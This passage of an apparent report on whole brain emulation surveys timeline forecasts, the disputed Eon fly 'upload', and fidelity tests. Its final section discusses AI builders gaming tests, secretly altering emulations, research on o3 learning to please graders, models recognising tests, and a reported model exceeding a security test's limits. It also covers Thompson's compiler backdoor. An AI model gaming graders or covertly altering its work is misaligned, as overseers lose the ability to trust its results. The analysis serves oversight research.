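| Sandberg | 2014 | A computer model combining uncertain estimates | Emulation technology in 2064 (median) |
| Amodei | October 2024 | Personal judgement | Uploading probably more than 5–10 years after powerful AI |
| Metaculus | October 2025 | 173 forecasters | First full human emulation in November 2073 |
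| Schons | 2026 | Cost trends and talks with over 50 researchers | Generic human emulation by the late 2040s |
| *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition* | 2026 | Adding up the steps that can't overlap | Human emulation six months to well over a year after AGI |
| Metaculus | July 2026 | 85 forecasters | 4.5 percent chance of uploading within five years of AGI |

Kurzweil called his date conservative, but it relied on brain-scanning robots that still don't exist, so it deserves little weight now.

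Schons expects AI to speed up some steps enormously, but doubts that the gains will multiply across dozens of steps, any of which can fail. He adds that much of the skill involved comes from years of hands-on work. He was responding to recent progress in AI, so his argument is weaker for an AI that is better than any human scientist. His date works better as an estimate of how long the job would take without such an AI. If it means about 22 years from now, the ninefold speed-up in the example above would reduce that to around two and a half years. His date is also for a generic emulation, so uploading a particular person would take longer.

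Metaculus is a website that combines volunteers' forecasts of future events. Its question *When will the human brain first be successfully emulated in full* (2019) has an estimate of 2073, with a wide range from 2042 to 2207. The forecasters agree much more about the order of events. In Metaculus' *Will human brain emulation be the first successful route to human-level digital intelligence?* (2016), 434 of them gave emulation a 1 percent chance of being first.

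*Five years after AGI, will human mind uploading have happened* (will_aldred, 2024), a question on Metaculus, is more useful here. In November 2025, 76 forecasters put the chance at 1 percent, and by July 2026, 85 forecasters put it at 4.5 percent. With so few forecasters, a handful of new forecasts could have caused the rise. In November 2025, Metaculus forecasters also gave a 65 percent chance that treatments for radically extending life would be widely available five years after AGI. Like Amodei, these forecasters expect AI to transform medicine long before it produces an upload.

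The forecasters do disagree with the memo, though less than they appear to from the numbers alone. AGI is a lower bar than superhuman AI, so the five years would start sooner and might include a long stretch in which AI was no better than good human scientists. The forecasters also had to allow for the chance that nobody would want to pay for uploading, or that governments would forbid it. Still, 4.5 percent is low, and anyone who expects uploading within a year or two of AGI should be able to explain why these forecasters are wrong.

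A few people expect uploading very soon. In a mailing-list post, *Brain uploading by October 2028*, Clark (2025) passed on a forecast that uploading would become an emerging technology in April 2028 and an existing one that October. Six months is the memo's best case, so a single failed mouse trial would delay uploading past October 2028.

### How much AI speeds up research today

Current AI is most useful for research that can be done on a computer. One of Amodei's examples is AlphaFold, an AI system that predicts the shapes of proteins and won its creators a Nobel Prize. It did far better than physics-based models that people had spent decades designing, though only on one narrow problem.

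Many biologists have doubted that AI can do much more than this, because better analysis cannot make up for missing or unreliable data. Amodei replies that powerful AI would also design and run the experiments, by controlling laboratory robots or telling people what to do. He thinks it could discover new tools and techniques, such as better microscopy, at least ten times as fast as people do. AlphaFold is only weak evidence for this, since it runs no experiments.

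Some of the computer work may be finished before superhuman AI arrives. AI already does much of the neuron tracing, and it can help write simulation software. If AI completes these jobs early, the wait after superhuman AI arrives will no longer include them. The physical work will still be left, and f will be smaller for the remaining work.

How long uploading would take depends partly on experiments. *State of Brain Emulation 2025 at a glance* names a shortage of good experimental data as the main barrier to better brain models, ahead of hardware and algorithms. Collecting this data can be very slow. Schons describes a project at Harvard, the Janelia research campus and Google to record a larval zebrafish's brain activity and then map the same brain. It took hundreds of attempts to get both recordings of 70,000 neurons and a brain scan from the same fish. A superhuman AI would probably have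 needed far fewer attempts, because it could prepare better and learn more from each failure, but it would very likely still have needed more than one.

Laboratory robots already do some of the routine work. An automated system for growing cells and moving liquids costs $1 million to $5 million, by the memo's estimate, and can look after about 38,000 small wells of neurons at once. Each batch takes two months to grow, so one system could supply roughly 200,000 wells a year. Extra systems would produce more neurons, but the first results would still take two months. Handling a million fragile blocks of brain tissue is a newer problem and, by the memo's guess, would require billions of dollars' worth of specially designed robots. Superhuman AI could design them quickly, but someone would still have to build them, test them on real tissue and fix the faults.

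### Ethics review and the first volunteers

None of the technical estimates includes approval time. Amodei points out that medicine can move quickly when a treatment clearly works. Regulators approved the first mRNA vaccines against COVID in nine months, and he thinks two months might have been enough. Much of the delay in ordinary drug trials comes from having to measure small benefits in large numbers of people, which would not be necessary for an upload that obviously worked.

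However, volunteers for a vaccine trial can expect to survive it, whereas uploading destroys the brain. An ethics committee would have to approve a procedure that could not be stopped halfway and whose side effects could not be treated afterwards. It would also have to decide whether the procedure was likely to succeed. *According to doctors, how feasible is preserving the dying* describes a survey of 312 neuroscientists in which the typical respondent gave a 40 percent chance that a well-preserved brain keeps its long-term memories and could eventually be uploaded. Convincing trials in mice and monkeys would raise that figure. Until then, a committee would have good reason to refuse, so it would probably insist on the monkey trial that the fastest schedules leave out.

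Some people who work in biostasis, the long-term preservation of people in the hope of reviving them later, expect regulatory approval to take decades. McKenzie, Cerullo and colleagues (2025) surveyed 22 of them in *Practitioner forecasts of technological progress in biostasis*. Respondents considered whole brain emulation the revival method most likely to be developed first, though they disagreed about whether it would count as revival. Asked when a regulator in a large country would first approve a preservation procedure because it appeared to keep the brain's information intact, eight were unsure. Five chose 2060 to 2100, the most popular range, and three expected approval by 2040. The sample is small, and McKenzie and colleagues acknowledge that people in the field are probably more optimistic than other scientists. The question also didn't assume superhuman AI, which could produce the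 evidence needed for approval much sooner.

The first human brain to be scanned may therefore belong to someone who has already died and agreed to the scan beforehand. No committee would then have to approve a death, and a well-preserved brain could be kept in storage until the animal trials were over. But the brain would have to be preserved soon after death. Most of the practitioners estimated that, even if cooling begins within minutes, the brain's synapses would probably become impossible to trace somewhere between three hours and five days after the heart stops. A donor would need a trained team nearby, and many people who wanted to take part would die too far from one or without warning.

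The first upload would also not make uploading available to everyone. Studies of long-term effects in people often take years, and regulators might reasonably want to see how the first few uploads did before allowing more. If they asked for five years of normal life, that wait could be longer than all the technical work. An emulation running at five times human speed could live through those five years in one year, but its family and friends could not interact with it at that speed, and they would be among the best judges of whether it had changed.

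## How to test whether an emulation is faithful

The schedules in the previous section include months of checking animal emulations before anyone scans a person. But even a builder who wanted to find every mistake would not know exactly what to check. Zanichelli and colleagues list the lack of standard evaluation criteria among the field's main problems. In March 2026, a company's claim to have uploaded a fruit fly showed how easily people can mistake a convincing video for a successful test.

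### What counts as an emulation

*State of Brain Emulation 2025* defines a "minimal brain emulation" as a model that meets the minimum requirements to count as an emulation. Schons (2025) defines a stricter category, the "biologically faithful emulation", in *A Guide to Brain Emulation Models*.

| | Minimal brain emulation | Schons' stricter definition |
|---|---|---|
| Neurons included | Nearly all | All, with a virtual body |
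| Wiring | Accurate map of the synapses | Verified map of the synapses |
| Cell types | Several types of cell | Many types, including cells other than neurons |
| Neuron model | At least point neurons, which have no internal compartments | Neurons with several compartments |
| Timing | Fast enough to follow spikes | Milliseconds |
| Learning | Not on the list | Connections that grow and disappear |
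| Chemical signals such as hormones | Not on the list | Several interacting systems |

A frozen emulation could meet the minimal definition, because the definition doesn't require learning. Its details are also unsettled. Zanichelli and colleagues count a model as covering the whole brain if it includes at least 90 percent of the neurons, but the website for their report gives 95 percent. The Berkeley fly model has 127,400 of the fly's 139,255 neurons, or 91.5 percent, so it meets only the lower threshold. It would probably fail the cell-type requirement anyway, because all its neurons share the same constants.

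These definitions describe only how a model is built, so researchers have to measure its faithfulness separately. *Functional Tests Guide Complex “Fidelity” Tradeoffs in Whole-Brain Emulation* (Linssen and Koene, 2025) proposes scoring the original and the emulation on a large set of standard tests and comparing the two sets of scores. Linssen and Koene don't expect everyone to agree on which tests to include or how much each should count, and they consider even a comprehensive set necessary but not sufficient.

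### The fly that Eon Systems said it had uploaded

In early March 2026, Eon's co-founder Alex Wissner-Gross posted a video of a virtual fly. The fly followed taste cues towards slices of banana, stopped to clean dust off its antennae, then went on to eat. A display beside it showed neurons lighting up and fading. In the accompanying post, excerpted in Human Progress' *The first multi behavior brain upload*, he wrote that the emulated brain's own circuits were driving these behaviours.

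On 8 March, in *We've Uploaded a Fruit Fly*, Andregg (2026) called the virtual fly "a real uploaded animal" with "91% behavior accuracy", but he did not define that figure. The figure matches the share of predictions that the Berkeley model got right in 2024, before the model had a body, so it is probably not a measurement of the virtual fly. Wissner-Gross gave 95 percent for the same brain model. Andregg did mention that the fly couldn't form long-term memories and that nobody knew what, if anything, it experienced.

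The posts received millions of views. Marginal Revolution's *A Fly Has Been Uploaded* (2026) said this was not a simulation, but noted that Eon had not yet published the work.

Two days after Andregg's announcement, the company explained what it had built in Eon Systems' *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026). The system joins the Berkeley brain model to NeuroMechFly, a virtual fly body with 87 joints that other researchers had already published. The two run in a loop with four steps:

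1. Something happens in the virtual world, such as dust landing on the antennae, and the software activates the sensory neurons that would detect it.
2. The brain model calculates how activity spreads through its neurons over the next 15 milliseconds.
3. The software reads a few descending neurons, which carry commands from the brain to the body, and converts their activity into a simple instruction such as "groom" or "turn left".
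4. The body carries out the instruction for 15 milliseconds, which changes what the fly senses, and the loop starts again.

The brain model therefore doesn't control the legs directly. When the simulated fly walks, one type of descending neuron sets its speed and two others steer. Controllers that engineers had trained to imitate real flies then move all six legs and keep the fly from falling over. In a living fly, circuits in the nerve cord do much of this, but Eon's model has no nerve cord. Eon also used only a handful of the fly's more than 1,000 descending neurons. The company compared the ones it used to a car's steering wheel, accelerator and brake, which let an observer predict where the car will go without modelling the engine.

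Eon was frank about the other limitations. Its team had chosen by hand how strongly each descending neuron should affect the body. The activity in the visual system was "decorative", meaning that it had little effect on the fly's behaviour. The model could not learn and had almost nothing corresponding to hunger or hormones, so it would respond to sugar the same way whether or not it had just eaten. Eon also warned against treating the result as proof that wiring alone can produce all of a fly's behaviour. Eon's account is a fair description of useful engineering, but it is very hard to reconcile with the claim that Eon had uploaded a fly.

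### What the critics said

The most detailed criticism is *No, a Fruit Fly has not been uploaded* (2026) by the Carboncopies Foundation, a non-profit that works on whole brain emulation. It argues that a body with built-in walking skills hides the brain model's mistakes, because the controllers turn even a badly timed signal into a normal step. Random signals, or signals from a different animal's brain, could also produce what looks like fly behaviour. The virtual world may also have been so simple that the fly only had one sensible thing to do.

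Some of the criticism came from Eon's own advisers. According to Mindplex's *So has a fruit fly been uploaded?* (2026), Kenneth Hayworth, president of the Brain Preservation Foundation, had privately urged the company not to claim an upload without very good evidence. Mindplex's writer agreed that the word "upload" was hype, but thought the early results were still worth celebrating.

Philip Shiu, who led the work on the Berkeley model and is now Eon's head of engineering, partly agreed with the critics. He says in The Transmitter's *‘Digital sphinx’ raises questions about connectome models* that the fly is not a full copy and that he might prefer to call it a digital twin or an embodied model. Andregg has defended the claim by arguing that uploading comes in degrees. But if a model counts as a partial upload because it uses some real wiring, the Berkeley model was already one in 2024, as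 were many other neuroscience models.

Within two weeks, a team at the University of Washington had shown that a virtual fly's ability to walk is weak evidence that its brain has been emulated faithfully. For *The digital sphinx*, Bing Wen Brunton and her colleagues connected a simulation of the roundworm's 302 neurons to a virtual fly body and trained an artificial network to translate the worm's signals into leg movements. The fly walked, even though a worm has no legs and its brain can't contain instructions for using them.

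The paper's reviewers liked the demonstration but found gaps in it. Brunton's team wrote that a randomly connected network would have worked as well as the worm's brain, but had not tried one. One reviewer pointed out that the worm's neurons might be contributing something real, because crawling and walking are both rhythmic. The same reviewer asked whether someone who didn't know the brain was a worm's could have discovered from the results alone that the model was meaningless.

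Eon's video of its fly has the same weakness as the sphinx, although Brunton's team trained the link between brain and body and Eon says it set its link by hand. A script with three rules could have produced much the same footage: groom when dusty, eat when touching food, and otherwise walk towards the taste.

The strength of a piece of evidence depends on how much more likely it would be if the claim were true than if it were false:

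strength = P(result if the emulation is faithful) / P(result if it is not)

A faithful brain and a three-rule script would both almost always produce the behaviour in the video, so the likelihood ratio is close to 1 and the video is hardly evidence. The experiments on the Berkeley model before it had a body were much better evidence, because when Shiu and his colleagues shuffled the model's connection strengths, it almost always stopped responding properly to sugar. Eon could run a similar check by giving the same body a shuffled brain, or the script, and reporting which behaviours got worse.

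Such checks are still uncommon. After the male fly's wiring map was released in September 2026, people posted videos of virtual flies playing Doom, Minecraft and the rhythm game Beat Saber. Mineault looked at the demos whose code he could find in *Are flies playing Beat Saber?* (2026). Most did not connect sensation to movement in a full loop. The Beat Saber fly had been trained so heavily on a single track that it made little use of what it saw and could not play any others.

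### Comparing behaviour

A test is most useful if a bad emulation would fail it. Behaviour is the easiest thing to test in a person, because psychologists already have hundreds of standard tests. Linssen and Koene suggest testing memory, planning, language, attention, dexterity, social understanding and the person's professional skills. The emulation should match the person's scores rather than beat them, so a faithful emulation of a dyslexic person would also be dyslexic.

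An emulation that fails these tests badly is clearly wrong, but passing them doesn't prove that it is faithful, because an imitation, such as the language model trained on a diary, could pass many of them too. An imitation is more likely to fail tests of things that people don't write down. In the Stroop test, for example, people name the colour of the ink in which a word is printed, and they slow down when the word "red" is printed in green. A person's messages contain almost no information about how much that person slows down, or which mistakes they tend to make when hurried.

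### Comparing brain activity

A builder can also compare the emulation's activity with recordings not used to fit it. *ZAPBench* (2025) is a public benchmark for doing this in larval zebrafish. It uses data from the zebrafish project described earlier, in which researchers recorded one fish's neural activity for several hours while showing it a range of visual stimuli. Competing models are given part of the recording and predict what each neuron does next. The wiring map of the same fish will let modellers measure how much knowing the connections improves their predictions.

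A good score on ZAPBench would not by itself show that a model is an emulation, because the benchmark accepts any forecasting method. A program that treats the recording as a video and predicts the next few frames might score well without containing anything that corresponds to a neuron. The score becomes much more informative once inspection has shown that the model has the right parts.

Brains are probably chaotic, so even an excellent emulation could predict the recorded activity exactly for only a short time. For longer periods, Linssen and Koene suggest comparing general patterns, such as how often neurons fire, how irregular the gaps between spikes are and which neurons tend to be active together. But the choice of pattern can change the result. *Mechanistic bridges from receptors to whole-brain dynamics* (2026), a paper about simplified models that replace groups of neurons with averages,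 warns that comparisons between models depend on the type of recording, the statistic used to summarise it and how researchers fit the models. Builders should therefore choose all three before seeing the results.

The same paper distinguishes how well a model matches a real brain from how well it matches a more detailed model. A builder who simplified an emulation to save money could check that the simplified version behaved like the detailed one, but it would inherit all of the detailed version's mistakes. Some useful checks don't require comparison with a real brain. If a simulation advances in time steps that are too long, its neurons start to fire in artificial unison, and a builder can detect this by shortening the steps and seeing whether the unison fades.

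The Carboncopies Foundation also wants emulations to match the animal when it isn't doing any task. One example is the fly's internal compass, a ring of neurons in which a patch of activity moves around as the fly turns. A script for finding bananas would not have this ring. If the ring formed in an emulation whose builders had not put it there or trained the model to produce it, that would be far stronger evidence of faithfulness than an emulated fly that walks.

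### Interfering with the brain

Recordings alone often don't show which neurons drive which, so a model can predict normal activity well even if it has the wrong causal links between neurons. Zanichelli and colleagues want tests that activate or silence the same neurons in the animal and in the emulation and compare the results. A model with the wrong links will often respond differently from the animal, even if it matched every recording of the undisturbed brain.

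Nobody could test every combination, since a fly has about 9.7 billion pairs of neurons. An emulation could pass thousands of these tests and still go wrong when two unusual things happened at once. Drugs would allow a broader test because an anaesthetic or a stimulant acts on many neurons together and its effects on behaviour are well known. But the builder would first have to model how the drug acts on the brain's receptors, so a failure might come from an error in the drug model.

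### Testing memories and learning

An upload also needs the memories of a particular person. Nobody has yet read a non-trivial memory from a wiring map. The Brain Preservation Foundation and the Carboncopies Foundation offer a $100,000 grand prize to the first team to do so using only a static map of synapses (Carboncopies Foundation, *Carboncopies Connect*, 2025). By December 2025 nobody had won, and the scientists involved were still discussing what should count as a non-trivial memory.

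A working emulation could be asked for a secret that only the original person knew. Before being uploaded, the person could choose three words at random from a list of 2,048, memorise them, tell nobody, and leave a sealed copy with a lawyer. The chance of guessing all three in order is 1 in 2,048³, or about one in 8.6 billion. If the emulation knew the words, the information must have come from the brain, since an imitation based on letters and videos would have no record of them.

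This would be extremely strong evidence about one kind of memory, but a well-rehearsed list is about the easiest thing to preserve. Faint memories, such as the layout of a childhood kitchen, would be a harder test. Testers should compare the emulation's answers with what the person said before the scan rather than with the truth. A faithful emulation should make the same mistakes about the kitchen and have forgotten the same things.

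An emulation could pass all the earlier tests and still be unable to learn, or learn by the wrong rules. The builder could teach an emulated animal a new task over several months and compare its progress with that of living animals. The original animal is dead, so the builder has to compare the emulation with the animal's relatives, which learn at different speeds from one another. Those differences could easily mask a small error, so the builder would need to test many emulations and animals, and look for errors that all the emulations shared.

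### Practising on artificial brains

All these comparisons depend on incomplete knowledge of the real brain. The Carboncopies Foundation is developing a Brain Emulation Challenge that avoids this by using artificial brains. Its software generates a network of simulated neurons, along with the scans and recordings a laboratory might have made of it. Researchers try to reconstruct the network from this data. The organisers know exactly what the original network contains, so they can tell each team where its method went wrong.

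Testing methods on an artificial brain is a good way to find ones that don't work. If a team can't recover a network whose every rule is known, it has little chance with a real brain. Success is less conclusive, because an artificial brain contains only what its designers put in. Real brains may depend on processes that nobody has discovered, and a method could score perfectly on the artificial brain while missing all of them.

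The other approach is to measure a small real brain as completely as possible. The McGovern Institute describes a proposal to supplement the worm's wiring diagram with the chemistry of each connection and recordings of the whole animal as it behaves. According to the Carboncopies Foundation, no brain had a validated working model as of late 2025, not even one with only a few hundred neurons.

### When the original is a person

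A human upload would be much harder to check than an animal emulation. The scan destroys the original, so every comparison has to use records made while the person was alive, and these will contain very little about individual neurons. Schons estimates that the best recordings cover about 80 percent of the neurons in a larval zebrafish, but only 2 percent in a mouse and roughly none in a human. The builder would have test results, medical scans, videos and friends' memories of the person, but couldn't get the original's answer to a question nobody had asked before the scan.

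Even a perfect copy would not do exactly what the person would have done. Two perfect copies started at the same moment would soon diverge because of random noise and small differences in what they saw. It would therefore not be an error if an emulation chose a different lunch from the one the person would have chosen.

Uploading would also change people for reasons other than errors in the emulation. Linssen and Koene expect that losing a biological body could alter someone's personality, desires and goals. They suggest testing the emulation immediately after the upload, before its new life has changed it much. Early testing makes sense for errors present from the start, but errors in learning would take months to appear, and by then they would be hard to distinguish from a normal reaction to being uploaded.

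Asking the emulation whether it is faithful would not help much. One respondent to McKenzie and colleagues pointed out that a faithful emulation of someone who was enthusiastic about uploading would, by definition, be enthusiastic too. An unfaithful one might express the same enthusiasm. Some people with brain damage sincerely insist that nothing is wrong with them, and a damaged emulation might be just as confident.

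### As different as one day from the next

People sleep badly, get distracted and change their minds, so nobody is exactly the same from day to day. This suggests that an upload should differ from the person no more than the person differed from one day to the next. Sandberg and Bostrom applied the same idea to neurons: an emulation's errors should be smaller than the brain's own noise.

To use this standard, the person would take the same kinds of test on many ordinary days before the scan. Suppose their reaction time averages 250 milliseconds and typically varies by 15 milliseconds from day to day. If the emulation's reaction time is 256 milliseconds one morning, that is well within the person's normal range.

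A sensible standard would compare days with days and months with months, because a small difference matters more if it persists. A person's speed varies from day to day, but an emulation that is always 6 milliseconds slow has changed, and averaging over many days reveals this. If daily results vary independently with standard deviation σ, the average of n days has a standard deviation of only σ/√n. When σ is 15 milliseconds, that is about 2.7 milliseconds for a 30-day average. An emulation whose monthly average was 6 milliseconds too high would therefore be further from the person's usual level than the person's own monthly averages normally were.

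An emulation's test results should match the person's in their average, in how much they vary from day to day, and in how they correlate with each other. If the person's reaction time averages 250 milliseconds, an emulation that took exactly 250 milliseconds every day would match the average but be unnaturally steady. If the person's memory is poor only when they are tired and slow, an emulation that was quick but forgetful would be unlike them on any day, even if each score was normal for them.

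The days also have to be comparable. Almost anyone differs more between sober and drunk than between Monday and Tuesday, so if drunk days counted, a permanently drunk emulation could pass, and nobody would accept that. The tests also have to distinguish the person from similar people. If the person's brother or sister could pass as them, the tests are too crude to show that the upload is that person.

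This would require months of testing while the person was healthy. Someone who died suddenly would have no such record, while someone dying slowly might have one made when they were already ill, and the scan would copy the brain as the illness had left it. People also get better at tests with practice, so the builder might want to restart the emulation from the same saved state before each session. McKenzie and colleagues note that some supporters of emulation would object, because they believe that each copy immediately becomes a separate person and that ending it would be killing someone.

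The standard also doesn't cover later years. Nobody knows who the person would have become, so after a while the builder could only check whether the emulation was changing about as much as people usually do.

### Whether the emulation is conscious

An emulation that passed every test would talk about pain and the taste of coffee just as the person had, and the same internal causes would produce the words. This would not settle whether it felt or tasted anything.

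Functionalists think a faithful emulation would be conscious. They define a mental state by its causes and effects, so it doesn't matter whether neurons or computer chips produce it. The philosopher David Chalmers supported a similar conclusion with a thought experiment in which surgeons replace someone's neurons one at a time with chips that respond to signals in exactly the same way. The person would behave normally throughout and would never report a change. If consciousness depended on living cells, it would have to fade or vanish without the person noticing, which Chalmers found hard to believe.

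Others think that consciousness depends on the biology of the brain. On this view, a computer model of a brain doesn't feel anything, just as a computer model of a storm doesn't make anything wet. Brinz (2026) makes a related argument in *From Simulating to Duplicating the Brain*, that a simulation shares only a mathematical structure with the brain. Functionalists reply that simulating some processes reproduces them. A simulated calculator, for example, does add. The disagreement is largely about whether a mind is more like a storm or a calculation. Someone who favours the biological view might have more hope for neuromorphic hardware, whose physical parts work more like neurons. Some of the practitioners whom McKenzie and colleagues surveyed expect that an upload might need such hardware.

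No behavioural or neural test can decide between these views, because the results would be the same under both. Linssen and Koene mention a test for consciousness that checks whether someone understands scenes from a film, but a faithful emulation would pass it if the original could, whether or not the emulation was conscious. The ratio of probabilities is therefore 1, as it nearly was for the fly video. Andregg and Mineault have no test that could settle their disagreement about virtual flies. Andregg takes the possibility that his fly has experiences seriously enough to want to give it a rich environment, while Mineault says flatly that virtual fly brains are not conscious.

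## Trusting emulations built by AI that people cannot check

The tests in the previous section work best with a builder who wants to find mistakes and can explain how the emulation works. If superhuman AI develops the science, people may never get an explanation they can follow, and they can't assume that the builder wants to find mistakes.

### When nobody can follow the science

When a human team makes a claim about the brain, its reasoning is part of the evidence, because other scientists can read it, look for gaps and design an experiment that might prove the claim wrong. A superhuman AI might instead produce a plasticity rule that combines thousands of interacting quantities, predicts neurons better than any rule people have written, and cannot be described more briefly. People could check the rule's predictions, but they would struggle to say whether it would still hold in untested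 conditions.

Doctors have often trusted treatments because they worked, without understanding how. For more than a century they had little idea how general anaesthetics worked, but they used them because patients went to sleep and woke up again. But waking up is easy to observe, and a drug can't adjust itself to do well in a trial the way an AI builder could adjust an emulation to do well in a test.

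People could still count the neurons, compare the wiring with the images and confirm that the model meets the minimal definition of an emulation. But as Zanichelli and colleagues stress, these checks wouldn't show that the model was accurate, and people would have to trust the rules that drive it.

### Error, imitation and alteration

An AI-built emulation could be unfaithful because of an honest error, a shortcut or a deliberate alteration.

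An honest error happens when the AI tries to build a faithful emulation and gets something wrong. For example, it might learn a plasticity rule from cultured neurons that doesn't quite hold in an adult brain. Such errors aren't designed to get past particular tests, so a varied set of tests has a fair chance of catching them. But a superhuman AI would already have fixed the mistakes people would think to look for, so any that remained would tend to be hard to notice.

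A shortcut reproduces the person's behaviour from records of it. A language model trained on a diary is the extreme case. More likely, the emulation has the right wiring, but the AI has adjusted its unknown parameters until its answers match the person's letters, videos and test results. Some fitting is legitimate, but an emulation could match the records and still work differently from the person's brain. Lappalainen and colleagues found this problem in the fly, where networks with the same wiring did the same task almost equally well but worked differently inside. The more of the person's recorded behaviour the AI uses for fitting, the less a match with that behaviour shows that the emulation is accurate. This can happen without the AI intending to deceive anyone, because training that rewards matching the records will tend to find shortcuts.

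An AI that is able to build a faithful emulation might deliberately alter it, for its own purposes or because someone told it to. The emulation might keep all of the person's memories and turns of phrase but trust a certain company more than the person did, or no longer object to something the person would have fought. The change could also stay hidden until a particular situation arose.

A test that catches one of these may miss another. Asking for the three secret words would expose a pure imitation but not an altered emulation, whose memories are real. A small change in someone's loyalties might also fall within the normal variation in their opinions.

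### What a passed test is worth

How much a passed test should raise confidence depends on how often unfaithful emulations pass it. If F means that the emulation is faithful, Bayes' rule gives

P(F | pass) = P(pass | F) P(F) / [P(pass | F) P(F) + P(pass | not F) P(not F)]

Suppose that faithful and unfaithful emulations are equally likely before the test, and that 95 percent of faithful ones and 5 percent of unfaithful ones pass. A pass then raises confidence that an emulation is faithful from 50 percent to 0.95/(0.95 + 0.05), or 95 percent. If the builder optimises for passing, so that 90 percent of unfaithful emulations pass, a pass raises confidence only to 0.95/(0.95 + 0.90), or about 51 percent, and so is almost no evidence of faithfulness.

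| Unfaithful emulations that pass | Confidence after a pass, starting from 50 percent | Starting from 10 percent |
|---|---|---|
| 5 percent | 95 percent | 68 percent |
| 20 percent | 83 percent | 35 percent |
| 50 percent | 66 percent | 17 percent |
| 90 percent | 51 percent | 10 percent |

More tests of the same kind would help surprisingly little. Suppose an emulation is as likely to be faithful as not, and faithful emulations always pass. If it passed ten independent tests, each of which 90 percent of unfaithful emulations would also pass, the chance that it is faithful would rise only to about 74 percent. If it passed two independent tests, each of which only 5 percent of unfaithful emulations would pass, the chance would rise to more than 99 percent.

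A builder could also reach that 90 percent pass rate without trying to cheat. Suppose an unfaithful emulation has a 5 percent chance of passing, and the AI changes something and tries again after each failure. If the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one pass in 45 attempts is 1 − 0.95^45, or about 90 percent. Testers therefore need to know how many versions failed before the one they are testing, but an AI with its own copy of the test could make all its failed attempts in private.

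### Whether AI learns to please its graders

Developers train AI models partly by reinforcement learning, in which an automatic grader scores the model's work and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. Developers hope the model learns to do the task well, but it might instead learn to produce whatever the grader rewards. The two lead to the same behaviour as long as the grader rewards the right thing, so developers can't tell from good scores which one the model has learned.

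Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) found a way to separate them in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*. They trained two copies of the same model on different sets of invented documents. One set claimed that the model's grader rewarded finishing the task while OpenAI's leadership preferred honesty, and the other claimed the reverse. Both copies then worked on a task that they could finish only by breaking a promise. A model that cares only about what its developers want should side with the leadership in both cases.

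The models were versions of OpenAI's o3 from different stages of its training, before any safety training. A late version broke its promise 87 percent of the time when it believed the grader rewarded finishing, and 9 percent when it believed the grader rewarded honesty. For an earlier version, the figures were 40 and 24 percent, so the model's belief about what the grader rewarded came to affect its behavior much more during training. In a separate experiment, a model trained to cheat on tests was more than twice as sensitive to the grader's preferences as the ordinary version.

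o3 is an old model by now, and the versions that people use do get safety training. The result is therefore evidence that this kind of training can produce grader-pleasing, and says less about how strong the tendency would be in a future AI that builds emulations. But the resemblance is uncomfortable, because an AI rewarded for emulations that pass fidelity tests would have the testers as its graders. Højmark and colleagues also warn that training against bad behaviour may only teach a model what its graders look for. Some models even recognised their experiments as tests and answered accordingly.

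Outside reviewers have found it hard to establish that current models are safe, even with a company's cooperation. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) of METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, assessed Anthropic's claim that the risk of catastrophic harm from its models' misalignment was low as of July 2026. Their best guess was that Anthropic was right, mainly because the models weren't capable enough to cause such harm. But they called the company's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and weren't confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. Nobody could give the same reassurance about a superhuman AI that builds emulations, because it would be used for its greater capabilities.

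Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) argues that severe, hidden misalignment across a model's behaviour is very unlikely, but rates safeguards as only "somewhat likely" to prevent a catastrophe if such misalignment exists. It lists as limitations that models may have stronger hidden abilities, or recognise tests more often, than Anthropic believes. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that after an Anthropic model went beyond the limits of a security test, the company and the UK AI Security Institute disagreed about whether newer models behaved better because of training or because they recognised the test.

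An outside audit would help only if the auditors could see and publish enough. For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it could help competitors. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) argues that evaluators should publish as much evidence as possible so that other scientists can judge it. She adds that scientists still have no settled methods for measuring whether a powerful AI would try to undermine human control. An audit of an AI that builds emulations would need such methods.

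### Proofs that a computer can check

A machine-checked proof lets people rely on an AI's work without trusting the AI. The AI writes the proof in a formal language such as Lean, and a small program called a kernel checks every step. People have to trust the kernel and understand the statement proved, but they don't need to read the proof.

This works even when the proof is far too long for anyone to read. For Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* (2026), Claude took 11 days to write 13 million lines of Lean, including 29,500 intermediate theorems. The theorem itself fits on one line: no positive whole numbers a, b and c satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ for any whole number n greater than 2.

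AI can also prove things about software. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes how the company and its partner Theorem used Claude to prove security properties of 123 open-source libraries. Smith's *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs* (2026) reports that the proofs run to 180 million lines. Reading them at one line a second without a break would take almost six years. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) explains that the proofs show that particular test programs won't crash on inputs smaller than 64 megabytes, within a mathematical model of one kind of processor and operating system. This is a narrow guarantee, since a program can do the wrong thing without crashing.

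People could ask for a proof that an emulation's software solves the neuron equations to a stated accuracy. They could also ask for a proof that every number in the emulation came from the scan through a published set of rules, with no other input. This second proof would rule out tampering with one person's emulation and stop the builder from using that person's letters and videos. People could then check one set of rules that applied to everyone, instead of trillions of synapses in each new upload.

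But those rules might be wrong, or might contain an alteration that affected everyone. They would probably include large neural networks, such as one that estimates a synapse's strength from its image. A proof could show that the network ran as intended, but not that its estimates were right. A proof checker could verify that a program computes certain equations, but not that the program is Alice, because nobody can write an exact specification of a person.

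### Tools that corrupt what they build

Even if the rules are correct, a corrupted tool could apply them wrongly. Ken Thompson, one of the creators of the Unix operating system, described this problem in his 1984 lecture *Reflections on Trusting Trust*. Programmers write source code that people can read, and a program called a compiler translates it into instructions for the computer. Thompson showed how to alter a compiler so that it secretly added a password of his own whenever it translated the Unix login program.

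Anyone reading the compiler's source code would have noticed this, so Thompson added a second alteration. When the altered compiler translated a clean copy of its own source code, it inserted both alterations into the new compiler. He could then delete both from the source. Programmers could read all of the source code, find nothing wrong, rebuild the compiler and still end up with a corrupted one.

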